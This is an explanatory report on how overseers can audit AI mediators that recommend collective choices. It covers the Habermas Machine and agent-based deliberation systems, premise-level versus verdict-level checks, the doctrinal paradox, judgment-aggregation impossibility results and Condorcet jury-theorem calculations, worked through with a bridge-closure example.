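# Checking the Premises or Checking the Verdict: Auditing AI Recommendations on Collective Choices

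## What an AI mediator recommends and what there is to check

An AI mediator is an AI system that takes in a group's views and evidence and recommends a collective choice or a common statement. The group might be a town council, a hiring committee or a few thousand people on a website. Most current mediators run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can read many written opinions and draft a response to all of them within seconds. Much of their appeal is that they can handle large groups. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy and advise on it, typically seats 50 to 200 people, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*, and takes a lot of time and money.

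A recommendation usually comes with reasons, some of which are factual claims. An overseer is the person or body responsible for checking the recommendation before or after anyone acts on it. The overseer can check the recommendation itself, the factual claims behind it, or both.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. A team led from Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

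In each session, a small group, typically of five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average, which usually gives a position and a justification. Members do not talk to one another. The machine uses their opinions to draft statements meant to express what the group has in common.

The AI mediator drafts a statement using two language models and a voting rule. The first model, a generative model, writes a batch of candidate statements, for example 32. The second, called a personalised reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The voting rule then combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and picks a winner. The rule is the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting in which near-identical candidates do not split the vote.

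The members then hold a real election, ranking several statements produced in this way. They write critiques of the top-ranked statement, and the machine uses these critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements by the same process. Members rank the revised statements too, then choose between the first winner and the top-ranked revision. One question takes about 15 minutes.

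By the measures its designers chose, the machine did well. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. In roughly two thirds of the final choices, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% over the session, while groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no increase in agreement.

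### What approval measures

All of those results concern preference or agreement, and the system that produced them is built on the same things. The generative model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, the reward model learned from their rankings, and the winning statement at each stage is the one the group, simulated or real, likes best. No step compares a statement with evidence about the world. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine cannot check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead it to produce an ill-informed statement. Their virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 participants, left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information and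 put the fair aggregation of opinions first.

Suppose that four of five residents believe a local bridge is sound, while the fifth has read the inspection report and writes that it is not. A statement that the bridge is sound will probably rank high on four of the predicted ballots and low on one. The fifth resident can object again in the critique round, where dissent does get extra weight. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and the revised statements gave their opinions a weight of about 36%. But dissenters get that extra weight because they dissent, so a resident who believed a false rumour about the bridge would benefit just as much as one who had read the inspection report.

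Approval is therefore some evidence that a statement is true when the members know the facts and would reject a statement that got them wrong. When few of them know the facts, a high score is little evidence. Likewise, on the voting-age question, if most members share a mistaken belief about how many 16-year-olds would vote, a statement that repeats the belief won't lose support for doing so.

Participants can also misjudge a discussion they have just taken part in. In two experiments with 879 people, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided a real charity budget, with a language model guiding the discussion in most rounds. Participants preferred the guided discussions, most often citing inclusiveness, but participation was no more equal in those discussions and consensus did not significantly improve. The model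 also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. No split of a charity budget is factually correct, so the experiments cannot show people approving of a falsehood, but they do show people approving of a discussion while holding a mistaken view of it. Enríquez and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that users may prefer validation to challenge and simplification to nuance.

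### Mediators that deliberate on people's behalf

Systems from 2026 take over more of the process. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each person an AI agent, which interviews them and then argues on their behalf in a discussion among agents. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, redrafts the policy as the discussion goes on. In the main version of the task, the result is a budget split among four priorities, so the output is a collective choice and no longer just a statement. The 746 human participants rated their satisfaction with the process at 6.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for a single AI that interviewed them and decided alone, and 7.6 for a discussion they joined in person.

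Anyone who has to check the outcome can learn from what gave agents influence. Across nearly 6,000 simulated deliberations, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes when their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later in the round. Telling the agent to argue more analytically, with structured logic in place of stories and emotional appeals, made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues leave techniques for more evidence-based discussion to future work.

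Habermolt, a public platform described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), goes further still and lets agents join deliberations while their users are away. Each agent keeps a written memory of its user's views, which it uses to write an opinion, rank the candidate statements and sometimes propose one of its own. The Schulze method again picks the winner. The platform had hosted 140 deliberations and 159 agents by May 2026. A language model scores each agent's actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and users get a weekly email with a request to review the riskiest one. Such a check makes sense because opinions that agents wrote unprompted resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable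 safeguard in a system that predicts people's support for policies. Users can see the interview passages related to a prediction about them and can dispute the prediction.

Both safeguards test factual claims about what the participants think, and a mediator can get these wrong. Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that with a thousand opinions as input, it is already hard to tell whether a group statement rests on opinions the model made up. But an agent that represents its user perfectly will also represent the user's mistakes, and neither safeguard would find those.

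Some researchers would rather AI did not make recommendations. Enríquez and colleagues want it to help people reflect, exchange views and find common ground without drawing conclusions for them. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine overrates agreement and reduces its participants to producing and evaluating opinions. If these critics are right, some groups should not ask a mediator for a recommendation, though groups that do ask still need someone to check it.

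### Premises, connection rule and verdict

Take a town that must decide whether to close a bridge. It has settled that it will close the bridge if and only if two things are true:

- (P) the deck is unsafe for present traffic;
- (Q) the detour can carry that traffic.

P and Q are the premises, the claims on which the recommendation depends, and both are factual. A premise can also be evaluative, such as the judgement that a town with no usable crossing is worse off than one with a risky crossing, but in this report "premise" on its own means a factual claim. The connection rule, in this case the town's "if and only if", determines which verdict follows from which premises. The verdict is the final recommendation, "close the bridge" or "do not close it".

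The deck is actually unsafe and the detour cannot handle the diverted traffic, so the bridge should stay open under the town's rule. The mediator correctly reports that the detour is inadequate and correctly recommends keeping the bridge open, but it wrongly reports that the deck is safe. Lorries keep using the unsafe deck, and nobody who relies on the record has a reason to post a weight limit or order repairs.

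With the facts as they are, the mediator could have returned any of four reports on the two premises:

| Deck, as reported | Detour, as reported | Verdict under the rule | Is the verdict correct? | Which premises are correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Cannot cope | Keep open | Yes | Both |
| Safe | Cannot cope | Keep open | Yes | Detour only |
| Safe | Can cope | Keep open | Yes | Neither |
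| Unsafe | Can cope | Close | No | Deck only |

Three of the four reports lead to the correct verdict, but only the first is right for the right reasons, meaning that the verdict and every premise behind it are correct. The number of wrong premises does not determine whether the verdict is correct. The third report gets both premises wrong and still reaches the correct verdict, while the fourth gets only one wrong and incorrectly closes the bridge. The table lists the possible reports but not how likely each one is. It also assumes a single mediator with one view of each premise. In a group that votes, the majority's views on the deck, the detour and the closure can conflict.

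### The two checks

A premise-level check tests each premise against evidence, regardless of the verdict. For the bridge, the overseer might send an engineer to inspect the deck and compare traffic counts with the capacity of the detour. The inspection would expose the error about the deck.

A verdict-level check tests whether the final recommendation is correct, regardless of its premises. The overseer might ask an independent panel to decide the case under the town's rule, then compare its answer with the mediator's. A competent panel would also say "keep it open", so the mediator's recommendation would pass. The panel's notes may well describe an unsafe deck, but the overseer compares only the verdicts.

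Checking only the premises can also miss errors. If the mediator correctly reports that the deck is unsafe and the detour is inadequate, but then recommends closing the bridge, both premises pass even though the mediator has misapplied the connection rule. A check on the verdict would catch this mistake. Language models can make it because the same system writes the reasons and the conclusion, and may have no separate step that derives the conclusion from the reasons. In the Habermas Machine, the reward model scores each statement as a whole, so a statement whose reasons do not support its position can win if people like it.

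Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) measured the two levels separately in an experiment reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty post. For each candidate, every member saw four facts that the whole group shared and two that nobody else saw. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and the group could identify the right one only by pooling what its members knew. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. The model was not given the answer, and it wrote either to each member privately or to the whole group.

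Without help, 32.6% of groups chose correctly. With private help 56.5% did (26 of 46), and the result with shared help was the same. In discussion, groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private help and 2.3 for groups with shared help. Only the increase with shared help was significant. The difference between the two kinds of help was too small to be sure of, but an overseer who looked only at the final choices would have had no reason to ask about it.

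Córdova and colleagues could score the choices because they had built the right answer into the task. The town has no known right answer against which to check the recommendation to keep the bridge open. Its overseer has limited time and money and must decide whether to spend them on testing the verdict, the claims about the deck and the detour, or both.

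## Why a group's premises and its verdict can conflict

When a mediator reports what a group thinks, the majority view of the premises may imply one verdict while most members favour the opposite one. This can happen even if every member reasons correctly. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, illustrates it with a court of three judges who hear a breach-of-contract case and must decide whether

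- (P) the contract forbade the defendant to do a particular thing;
- (Q) the defendant did it;
- (R) the defendant is liable.

The law supplies the connection rule: R if and only if P and Q. The judges disagree as follows:

| | P: forbidden? | Q: done? | R: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

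Each judge follows the law. Judge 2, for instance, thinks the defendant did not take the forbidden action and so finds no liability. Yet the court holds by majority that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant took it, and that the defendant is not liable, a combination the law rules out. This happens because different judges make up the majorities on the two premises. Judges 1 and 2 accept P, Judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and only Judge 1 accepts both.

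### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American legal scholars, noticed the problem in 1986, though the Italian legal theorist Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. Kornhauser later named the problem the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that serves as a court's connection rule. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager conclude that a group in this position can vote on its reasons or on its outcome, but cannot do both and stay consistent.

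The paradox has occurred in real courts, and *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley, 2012) sets out the votes in several cases. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989), a lawsuit against a state could go ahead only if Congress had the power to allow such suits and had used that power in a particular statute. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices answered yes to each question, but only four answered yes to both. Justice White answered no to the second question but voted to let the suit proceed so that the outcome would match the majority's answers.

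In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) argued that the problem extends beyond courts to hiring committees, trusts, public bodies and any other group that must justify its decisions by agreed considerations. He renamed it the discursive dilemma. It is "discursive" because it arises whenever a group bases its judgments on reasons, and a "dilemma" because the group must choose between two options that each have a drawback.

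Most writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin (2012) distinguishes them in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*. He describes the doctrinal paradox as a conflict between two methods of reaching a verdict under a fixed rule. He describes the discursive dilemma as a contradiction among the group's majority views when members also vote on the rule connecting the premises to the verdict. The town with the unsafe bridge has already settled its rule, so its case is a doctrinal paradox. If residents also disputed whether an adequate detour should matter, a mediator would have to report their views on the rule as well.

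### Two procedures and their results

A group can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the premises or only on the verdict. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on each premise, and the connection rule determines the verdict. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member works out a verdict, and the group votes on the verdict. The three judges would find the defendant liable under the first procedure and not liable under the second.

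Under the premise-based procedure, a group may adopt a verdict that most of its members reject. The conclusion-based procedure follows the members' verdicts but leaves the group without a position on the premises. France's Constituent Assembly used the conclusion-based procedure in 1789 to decide whether to have two legislative chambers. List describes the case in *Collective Wisdom*, taking it from the social theorist Jon Elster. In simplified terms, reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the regime, which they did not want. Radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Only the moderates both wanted stability and expected two chambers to bring it. The Assembly voted directly on the proposal and rejected it, although sincere votes on the two premises might have led to its adoption. One premise, that stability was desirable, was a value judgment, so the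 problem is not limited to disputes about facts.

The conflict can also arise when a rule joins premises with "or", so that R holds if either P or Q does. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the Supreme Court could let residents of the District of Columbia use the federal courts for a certain class of lawsuit on either of two grounds. Three justices accepted the first ground and two others accepted the second. The Court therefore allowed the suits by five votes to four, although it rejected the first ground by six to three and the second by seven to two.

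With three premises, a majority can accept each premise even though every member rejects the verdict that follows from them. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells a case of Pettit's in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if they believe that the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

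| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Employee B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (unanimous) |

Each employee has one objection, and no two share it. The premise-based procedure would commit them to a sacrifice that none of them supports.

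List works out when such conflicts are likely in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. Suppose a verdict requires two premises to be true, and the members of a large group judge independently. If each member has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, a majority will almost certainly accept each one. But only 36% of members will accept both, so a majority will almost certainly reject the verdict. The same happens at any probability between 50% and about 71%, the point at which half the members accept both premises. The conflict becomes rare if members are more likely than not to reject one of the premises. Real opinions are seldom independent, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a mediator working with thousands of people can't rely on the size of the group to prevent the problem. When there are modest majorities for each premise, a conflict becomes more likely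 as the group grows.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with some other method does not solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of three or more that must judge at least two separate propositions and a third built from them, such as "P and Q", "P or Q" or "if P then Q". No method of combining the members' judgments can meet all four of these conditions:

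- It accepts any combination of opinions, as long as each member is consistent and takes a position on every proposition (universal domain).
- It always produces a group view that is consistent and takes a position on every proposition (collective rationality).
- It decides each proposition only by what members think of that proposition, and applies the same test to all of them (systematicity).
- It gives every member equal weight (anonymity).

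The case of the three judges shows why. If the method treats members alike and propositions alike, only the number of supporters can determine whether the court accepts a proposition. If two supporters are enough, the court accepts P, Q and "not liable", and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the court cannot accept P, so it must accept "not P", which only Judge 3 supports. One supporter is then enough, so the court must also accept "liable", which only Judge 1 supports. It would then hold the defendant liable for doing something that the contract did not forbid.

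Every procedure that avoids the conflict violates at least one condition. The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because the group's verdict depends on members' views of the premises and not on their views of the verdict. The conclusion-based procedure also treats premises and verdict differently, and it violates the part of collective rationality that requires the group to take a position on every issue. Letting one judge decide would satisfy every condition except anonymity.

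A group can also do without universal domain if its members can be arranged in a row so that, on every proposition, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. List notes that discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but a mediator cannot count on it.

Of the four conditions, systematicity is probably the easiest to give up. Mongin argues that it has no moral standing of its own and that its merits are technical. Without it, however, members may gain by misreporting their views, a problem discussed later in the report.

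Distance-based rules also give up systematicity, but they don't prioritize either the premises or the verdict. They select the consistent set of answers closest to the members' answers overall. In the simplest version, the distance between two sets is the number of propositions on which they differ, and the rule selects the set with the smallest total distance from all members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies this to the three judges and gets a three-way tie, because each judge's own set of answers has a total distance of 4, so the court would need a further rule to break the tie.

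### What a mediator can faithfully report about a group

Suppose the town council has seven members and an AI mediator must summarise their views on the bridge. The connection rule is still to close the bridge if and only if the deck is unsafe and the detour can carry the traffic.

| Members | Deck unsafe? | Detour can cope? | Close the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
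| Three members | Yes | No | No |
| Two members | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–2 | Yes, 4–3 | No, 5–2 |

The mediator could accurately write either "Most of you think the deck is unsafe, and most of you think the detour can cope" or "Most of you oppose closing the bridge." A reader who saw only the first statement and applied the town's rule would expect the bridge to close, but a reader who saw only the second would expect it to stay open.

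Ambiguous wording can make matters worse. "Most of you think the deck is unsafe and the detour adequate" could mean that each claim has a majority, which is true, or that most members believe both claims, which is false because only two of the seven do. An overseer should therefore check a summary against the number of members who accept each claim and each combination of claims.

Mongin describes a judge in much the same position as the mediator. Three judges have sat separately and ruled on similar cases, and a fourth has to make the best of their rulings. The fourth judge can follow their verdicts or their findings on the separate issues, and the rulings alone do not determine which. The mediator faces that choice as soon as it goes beyond reporting the council's views and recommends something on the strength of them. Here is what several methods would return for the same seven opinions:

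| Method | Deck unsafe? | Detour can cope? | Close the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on everything | Yes | Yes | No (contradictory) |
| Premise-based procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion-based procedure | No finding | No finding | No |
| Supermajority of five | Yes | No finding | No |
| Distance-based, every difference counted | Yes | No | No |
| Distance-based, linked differences counted once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

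Requiring more than two thirds of the votes, or five of the seven members, prevents an outright contradiction. Any three propositions with that much support must share at least one supporter, and no consistent member supports a contradiction. However, the council would still accept that the deck is unsafe and that the bridge should stay open. Under the town's rule, these together imply that the detour cannot cope, but the council would not state this conclusion because only three members believe it.

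The last two rows differ because of a criticism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Duddy and Piggins. If two members agree that the deck is unsafe but disagree about the detour, they must also disagree about closing the bridge, so the simple distance counts one disagreement twice. With double counting, the closest consistent answer is "unsafe, cannot cope, keep open", at a total distance of 8, compared with 10 for "unsafe, can cope, close". If the rule instead counts the smallest number of logically coherent steps from one set of answers to another, the totals become 6 and 5, and the council closes the bridge. Distance-based rules guarantee a consistent result, but someone has to choose the distance, and here that choice determines whether the bridge closes.

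Before checking whether the mediator is faithful to the group, an overseer must therefore say whether that means following the group's premises or its verdict. Otherwise, the overseer could pass or fail the same recommendation by choosing between the two afterwards.

Whether to go by a group's premises or its verdict depends partly on the question. In Kornhauser and Sager's example of three friends choosing a restaurant, only the friends' final preferences matter, and it would be odd to overrule them because of their reasons. The council's disagreement about the bridge is different because it concerns facts. Even on factual questions, Kornhauser and Sager reject any general rule that favours premises or verdicts, partly because members may be much surer of one than of the other. Pettit prefers premises, so that people can hold a group to the reasons it gives, but he also allows the group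 to keep its verdict and revise a premise instead.

A mediator could help with such a revision by reporting all three counts, pointing out the conflict and asking the council to reconsider. The Habermas Machine's critique round would suit this, though nobody currently counts members' views on each premise separately.

So far, this section has considered fidelity to the council's views, which is separate from whether those views are true. The majority is wrong about the detour, which is in fact inadequate, and a mediator that faithfully reports the majority's premises will repeat the error. The table of methods does not depend on the bridge's actual condition. The next section discusses how accurate the two voting procedures tend to be.

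### Does the problem apply to a single mediator?

The paradox concerns votes, so it does not always apply to an AI mediator, which is a single system. If a mediator judges each premise itself and applies the connection rule correctly, its findings and its verdict cannot contradict each other. The impossibility theorem does not apply in that case either, because there are no separate opinions to combine.

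But a single system may contain several sets of judgments. Pettit imagines himself as a committee of three selves deciding whether to buy a Volvo. The economic self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive, the ecological self wants no car but thinks a Volvo is the best kind, and the social self wants both a car and a Volvo. Each premise wins two to one, but only the social self accepts both, so the committee rejects the purchase two to one. The same pattern could appear when an operator runs the same language model seven times on the bridge question and takes the most common answer to each part, or when a mediator is made up of several agents that vote.

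A single reasoner can also seem to produce the paradox by turning degrees of confidence into yes-or-no answers. Kornhauser and Sager describe an expert who leans towards each of two claims but is too unsure of each to believe that both hold. If a mediator is 60% confident that the deck is unsafe and, independently, 60% confident that the detour can cope, it should be only 36% confident that both are true. It might then report "unsafe", "can cope" and "keep open". The overseer could clear this up by asking for the percentages.

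A contradiction in a summary of a group's views may accurately report what the members think. If the contradiction is in a mediator's own reasoning, the overseer should find out whether it came from misapplying a rule, combining several runs or agents by vote, or rounding confidence levels to yes and no.

By contrast, a single decision-maker can reach a correct verdict from incorrect premises. The mediator that wrongly called the deck safe made one judgment on each premise and applied the rule correctly, so an overseer who searched its report for contradictions would find none.

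## Estimating how many correct verdicts rest on wrong premises

How often a mediator reaches a correct verdict from wrong premises depends on how accurate it is, how many premises it judges and how often such premises are true. A short calculation gives this rate under a few simplifying assumptions.

### One mediator

Suppose 100 towns each apply the earlier rule to their own bridge, closing it when P (the deck is unsafe) and Q (the detour is adequate) are both true. The base rate, q, is the chance that a premise is true before anyone judges it, and is 0.5 for both premises. The mediator's accuracy, p, is the chance that it judges a premise correctly, and is 0.8 for both premises, whether they are true or false. Suppose also that the premises are independent and that a mistake about one does not make a mistake about the other more likely.

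On average, the mediator would then produce these results:

| The facts | Towns | Correct verdict, both premises right | Correct verdict, a premise wrong | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 25 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| One true, one false | 50 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Both premises false | 25 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 18 | 18 |

The mediator gives the correct verdict in 82 towns, but 18 of those verdicts (22%) rest on at least one wrong premise, leaving 64 towns where both the verdict and the premises are correct. A perfect verdict-level check would find errors only in the other 18 towns, where the verdict is wrong, while a perfect premise-level check would find errors in all 36.

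The same reasoning works for any number of premises, k, that must all hold. The chance that the mediator gets every premise right is pᵏ. To find the chance of a correct verdict, start with the chance that the correct answer is "yes", which is qᵏ. The mediator answers "yes" when it reports every premise as true. It reports a given premise as true if the premise is true and it judges correctly, or if the premise is false and it judges wrongly. The chance of that is

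s = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p),

so the mediator answers "yes" with chance sᵏ. The chance that the correct answer and the mediator's answer are both "yes" is (qp)ᵏ. The verdict is wrong when only one of them is "yes", which happens with chance qᵏ + sᵏ − 2(qp)ᵏ. The chance of a correct verdict is therefore

1 − qᵏ − sᵏ + 2(qp)ᵏ.

With q at 0.5 and p at 0.8, the formulas give:

| Premises | Correct verdict | Every premise right | Share of correct verdicts resting on a wrong premise | Correct verdicts from always answering "no" |
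|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 64.0% | 22% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 87.8% | 51.2% | 42% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 32.8% | 66% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 10.7% | 89% | 99.9% |

As the number of premises grows, the mediator makes more mistakes about them but gives more correct verdicts. Each extra premise is another chance to make a mistake, but it also makes it less likely that all the premises hold, so "no" is more likely to be correct. With five premises, a program that always answered "no" would be correct slightly more often than the mediator. An overseer who saw only the mediator's 95.8% accuracy could easily mistake it for skill, even though the mediator would recognise only a third of the few cases where the correct answer is "yes".

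The share of correct verdicts that rest on a wrong premise also depends on the base rate, q. If 90% of such premises are true, the share is 6% for the mediator's verdicts on two premises, and if 10% are true, it is 32%. The mediator gets both premises right 64% of the time in either case, since pᵏ does not depend on q.

### Why only one kind of verdict is at risk

In the table of 100 towns, no correct verdict rests on a wrong premise when both premises are true. The same holds for every "and" rule. If the mediator applies the connection rule properly, it answers "yes" only when it reports every premise as true. A "yes" is correct only when every premise is true, so a correct "yes" never rests on a wrong premise. A correct "no" needs only one false premise and one rejected premise, and these can be different premises.

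Under an "or" rule, a correct "yes" can rest on wrong premises. Suppose another town closes its bridge if the deck is unsafe or the piers are eroded. The deck is sound and the piers are eroded, but the mediator reports an unsafe deck and sound piers. Its recommendation to close the bridge is correct, but the repair crew goes to the deck. A correct "no" can't rest on wrong premises under this rule, because the mediator reaches "no" only by rejecting both premises, and "no" is correct only if both are false. The formula for verdict accuracy still applies with 1 − q in place of q.

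An overseer who confirms a "yes" under an "and" rule has also confirmed the premises, but after confirming a "no" the overseer knows only that at least one premise is false, not which.

### Panels and the Condorcet jury theorem

A mediator may pool several judgments, either from members of a group or from repeated runs of a model. The basic result about pooling is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters judge whether a claim is true, that each has the same chance of being correct, above 0.5 and below 1, and that their mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be correct than any one voter, and its chance of being correct approaches 1 as the group grows.

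To calculate the majority's accuracy, m, add up the chances of every way in which a majority can be correct. For a panel of three, either all three members are correct or exactly two are:

m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.7, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. In general, the sum runs over every j from (n + 1)/2 to n, and each term is C(n, j)pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Eleven members with the same accuracy reach 92.2%.

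These are averages over all votes, and a close vote deserves less trust. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority winning by d votes is correct as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is each member's accuracy. If p is 0.7, a panel of three is correct 92.7% of the time when all three agree. When they split two to one, the majority is correct only 70% of the time, no more often than a single member. An overseer who receives a panel's finding on a premise should therefore also ask for the vote count.

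The theorem can still hold if its conditions are loosened somewhat. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, note that members may differ in accuracy as long as their average is above 0.5. A large group then still does well, but a small one may do worse than its best member, which *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) also allows for. For example, if one member has an accuracy of 0.9 and two have 0.6, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Premises may also have more than two possible answers, as with the number of vehicles an hour the detour can take. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends this kind of theorem to several issues at once, with answers on a scale.

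### Voting on the premises or on the verdict

Bovens and Rabinowicz used the jury theorem to ask whether the premise-based or the conclusion-based procedure more often finds the truth. In their example, a department votes on whether to give a candidate tenure, which the candidate should get if and only if both teaching and research are good enough.

If the panel has three members, each with an accuracy of 0.7, and the base rate is 0.5, then under the premise-based procedure it acts like a single judge with accuracy m = 0.784. By the earlier formula, its verdict is correct 80.7% of the time. It gets both premises right 61.5% of the time (m²).

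The conclusion-based procedure takes more work, because a member's chance of voting for the correct verdict depends on the facts:

- If both premises are true, a member must get both right, which has chance p², or 0.49.
- If only one is true, a member goes wrong only by accepting both, which means being right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. The chance of that is p(1 − p), or 0.21, so the member votes correctly with chance 0.79.
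- If both are false, a member goes wrong only by being mistaken about both. The chance of that is (1 − p)², or 0.09, so the member votes correctly with chance 0.91.

Putting each of these chances into the formula for a majority of three gives the last column of this table:

| The facts | How often they arise | Correct verdict, premise-based | Correct verdict, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 25% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
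| One true, one false | 50% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Both premises false | 25% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Average | | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The two procedures reach the correct verdict almost equally often, with the conclusion-based procedure slightly ahead. They differ much more in how often they are right for the right reasons. A panel that votes only on the verdict has no collective view of the premises, so Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as right for the right reasons when a majority of its members each judge both premises correctly. The conclusion-based procedure is right for the right reasons 48.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the premise-based procedure. A single member would judge both premises correctly 49% of the time, slightly more often than the conclusion-based panel meets this standard.

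Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure can never do worse than the conclusion-based procedure on this measure. It succeeds if one majority is right about P and another majority, perhaps made up of different people, is right about Q. The conclusion-based procedure succeeds only if a single majority is right about both, and in that case the premise-based procedure succeeds too. Only the premise-based procedure succeeds if both premises are true and the members vote as the three judges in the contract case did, because each premise then has a correct majority but only one member is right about both. As long as such a pattern can occur, the premise-based procedure is strictly better.

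Bovens and Rabinowicz find that even when only the verdict matters, the premise-based procedure is correct more often over most of the range they examined. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when the panel is small, its members are not very accurate and the base rate is low. This is because it more often reaches a correct "no" by mistake. Low accuracy produces more mistakes, and a low base rate makes "no" correct more often.

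### What happens as panels grow

With eleven members instead of three, and the same accuracy of 0.7, the premise-based procedure gives the correct verdict 92.5% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 86.1%. The premise-based panel is right for the right reasons 85.0% of the time, up from 61.5% with three members, while the conclusion-based panel's figure falls slightly, from 48.5% to 47.3%.

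List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, explains why extra members do not help. As in the earlier example of a large group, members whose accuracy is below about 0.707, the square root of 0.5, are each more likely than not to reject a true "P and Q", and adding members makes the rejection more certain. List proves what happens to both procedures as the panel grows without limit:

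- The premise-based procedure approaches certainty, both for the verdict and for the right reasons, at any accuracy above 0.5.
- The conclusion-based procedure approaches certainty on both counts if accuracy is above 0.707.
- Between 0.5 and 0.707, the conclusion-based procedure almost always gives the wrong verdict when both premises are true and the correct verdict when they are not. It is almost never right for the right reasons.

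At a base rate of 0.5, a very large conclusion-based panel in that middle range would be correct about 75% of the time, the same as if it always answered "no". Its one advantage is that it approaches the correct verdict faster than the premise-based panel when at least one premise is false.

List also allows members to be more accurate on one premise than on the other. If p₁ is their accuracy on P and p₂ their accuracy on Q, a large group using the conclusion-based procedure will recognise a true "P and Q" when p₁ × p₂ exceeds 0.5. Members who are 90% accurate about the deck and 55% accurate about the detour fall just short, at 0.495. With k premises of equal difficulty, members' accuracy on each must exceed the k-th root of 0.5, which is 0.79 for three premises, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. Members must therefore be very accurate for a vote on the verdict alone to work when a recommendation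 has many premises. For "or" rules, the same results hold with true and false exchanged, so the problem arises when every premise is false.

The thresholds also show when the two procedures will disagree. If both premises are true and members have an accuracy of 0.7, the procedures return different verdicts 13% of the time with three members and 38% of the time with eleven. List offers some evidence that real votes can scatter this way. In a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental proposals, fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had supported the full combination of results. This was not a doctrinal paradox, because no further verdict depended on the three results, but a vote on the winning package would presumably have failed.

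### Which errors each procedure makes

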